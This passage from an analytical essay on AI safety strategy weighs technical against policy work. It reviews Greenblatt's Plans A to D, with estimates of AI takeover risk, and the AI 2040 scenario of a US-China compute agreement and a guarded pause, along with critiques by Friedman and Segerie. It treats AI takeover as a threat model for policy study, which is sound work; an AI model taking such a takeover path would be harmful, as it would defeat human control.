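Policies that are easier to adopt also tend to be less likely to last. Suppose an executive order has an 80% chance of adoption and a 25% chance of lasting if adopted, and those odds are reversed for a statute. Each then has a 20% chance of doing lasting good. Biden's order and SB 1047 roughly fit this pattern.

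The result in this example depends heavily on the square roots, which make the first unit of policy effort extremely valuable, whereas one part-time lobbyist might achieve nothing. The formula also assumes that policy work never does harm. If early lobbying produces a bad law, or warnings persuade a government to race, the payoff can be negative and the right amount to spend is zero. This was close to Karnofsky's reason for holding back. The formula overstates the value of technical work as well, because it assumes that companies use all of it.

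### Did the assumption push effort into the labs?

If planners expected nothing from governments, they should have put most of their people into technical work, and at first sight they did. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that in 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 100 on everything else, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 there were about 600 in technical work and 500 in the rest, so the technical share had fallen from 75% to about 55%. In the terms of the illustration, the 2022 split was the best one for k of about 0.58 and the 2025 split for k of about 0.91, as if people in the field had decided that policy work was worth about 50% more.

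These figures are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Organisations that existed by the end of 2022 also account for 294 of the 489 non-technical staff on the detailed 2025 list, so either they had nearly tripled in size or the 2022 estimate missed a lot of people. Some of these organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, work mostly on existing harms from AI. Still, McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, so the growth was real, though its size is uncertain.

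Funding figures are less informative. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022, and *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that it spent $35 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Neither source separates technical from policy grants, so the figures show only that the field had much more money.

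The shift in staff after 2022 fits the static-world assumption, since people moved into policy once politics had visibly changed, but it also has simpler explanations. Many policy jobs did not exist in 2022. Governments created the AI Office and the British and American institutes after ChatGPT's release, and these three together account for 85 of the non-technical staff in 2025. The field had also recruited heavily among computer scientists and mathematicians, who were likely to choose technical problems whatever they thought about politics.

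In 2023, Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* listed four kinds of helpful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are successful but careful, and information security. He thought the field gave little emphasis to standards and security. The theory that planners had written off governments would explain the neglect of standards but not of security. A company can protect its models from theft without any government, so a planner who expected no outside help should have cared a great deal about security. People in the field seem to have preferred research problems to either kind of work.

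Segerie's evidence suggests the same thing. He cites a count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. These people chose to work on policy, so they are unlikely to have thought it hopeless, yet most of them study it rather than talk to officials. Segerie blames status, since researchers get credit for papers and nobody counts how many minds an advocate changes. He would like at least one advocate per researcher, though the organisation he runs would benefit from that change.

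Karnofsky's own nearcasts probably had a small effect in the same direction. *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* suggests tools a company can use by itself, such as reading and altering a model's internal states, and training deliberately limited systems that do not plan far ahead. But he was asking what Magma could do, and he dealt with governments elsewhere. Holding politics fixed may have made it easier for people to do what they already wanted. The figures do not show a larger effect.

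### Greenblatt's plans

Later planners have mostly stopped leaving politics out. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes four plans that differ mainly in how hard the world is trying to prevent an AI takeover.

- In Plan A, governments have a strong international agreement with real enforcement and slow AI development down.
- In Plan B, the American government wants to buy time for safety but has no such agreement.
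- In Plan C, the leading company is willing to spend its lead over its rivals on safety, without much help from government.
- In Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted.

Magma has a lead and careful managers, so it belongs in Plan C. By Greenblatt's account, then, Karnofsky assumed a company more careful than the real ones. A planner who held both the politics of 2022 and company behaviour fixed would have been in Plan D, with far fewer options.

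Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since become less optimistic about how much an agreement would help, and his revised figures are about 45% and 19%. An almost ideal version of Plan A would carry roughly half that 19% risk. These are one researcher's judgements, and the revision shows how uncertain they are. If policy work made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, it would reduce the risk of takeover by 0.38 percentage points on the first estimates and 0.26 on the revised ones. The benefit is about a third smaller, but still substantial for anyone who accepts estimates of this size.

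### AI 2040: Plan A

Greenblatt then helped to write a detailed version of the most ambitious plan. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the other authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

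In the scenario, the United States and China agree by 2029 to prevent a runaway race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, expecting to find about 98.5% of them, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Then they raise the permitted level of AI ability together, and in the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend the following years working on alignment under heavy guard.

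Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a long interview with Kokotajlo, list four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle addresses the danger that politics will change again. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race would be faster than the one it had stopped. The countries would therefore build new data centres that could be destroyed if the deal failed. Alexander also gives the fragility of treaties as a reason not to delay for fifty years, since the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

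Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat a collapse of the agreement as a serious possibility and design for it, but their account of how the agreement begins holds American politics fixed at an unusually high level of wisdom. According to Alexander, America in the scenario "makes only good choices", while other countries pursue their own interests and sometimes try to cheat.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. An American president also has to deal with Congress, courts, states and private owners. Friedman notes that much of the equipment for checking compliance does not exist yet, and would prefer to start with narrow, reversible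 steps such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections.

The objection about bargaining is strong. The complaint about assuming political change is a little unfair, because a recommendation can reasonably describe what a willing president should do. But it is fair to ask how likely such a president is. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15%. Friedman also cites the team's estimate of about 48% for the chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Taking 5 to 20% for adoption and 52% for survival gives a 3 to 10% chance of a deal that still works well after ten years. In the illustration, the relative payoff would have to be between about 10 and 40 for these odds to justify an even split. Someone who thinks human survival depends on the deal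 may well accept a number in that range.

The scenario has presidential candidates competing to sound tough on AI but never considers that the government might take over the companies, another gap that a reader pointed out in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. A takeover would have seemed far-fetched in 2022, but after the Fable 5 directive it deserves at least a brief discussion.

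According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely depends on it. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, though not very hopeful about either. Since 2022 there have been several domestic laws on frontier models and no binding treaty, which supports this ordering.

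### Segerie's objection

Segerie objects that plans of this kind treat political will as fixed. Greenblatt's four plans set out what to do at each level of will, and *AI 2040* describes what to do once there is plenty. Segerie wants more attention to how the world gets from one level to the next. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, he argues that the first step from Plan D to Plan A is to agree on the problem, and that "we are far from it".

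He is right that this is missing, which is odd given how valuable it is by the plans' own numbers. The static-world assumption of 2022 treated political will as low, and *AI 2040* treats it as high. Neither addresses what it would take to change it.

It is less clear how far advocates can change politics. Segerie's best example is from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a statement about superintelligence, which led to hearings. But he also cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods of persuasion measured, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concedes that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than all civil society groups combined.

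However, in Segerie's meetings with ministers' staff, Mythos only made people take cyberattacks more seriously, and some asked whether it was hype. He says CeSIA tried to use the moment to explain loss of control, but made mistakes and was too slow. He now wants organisations to have their analysis, and above all their contacts, ready before the next incident. Karnofsky gave similar advice about policy proposals in 2022, when there was much more time to prepare.
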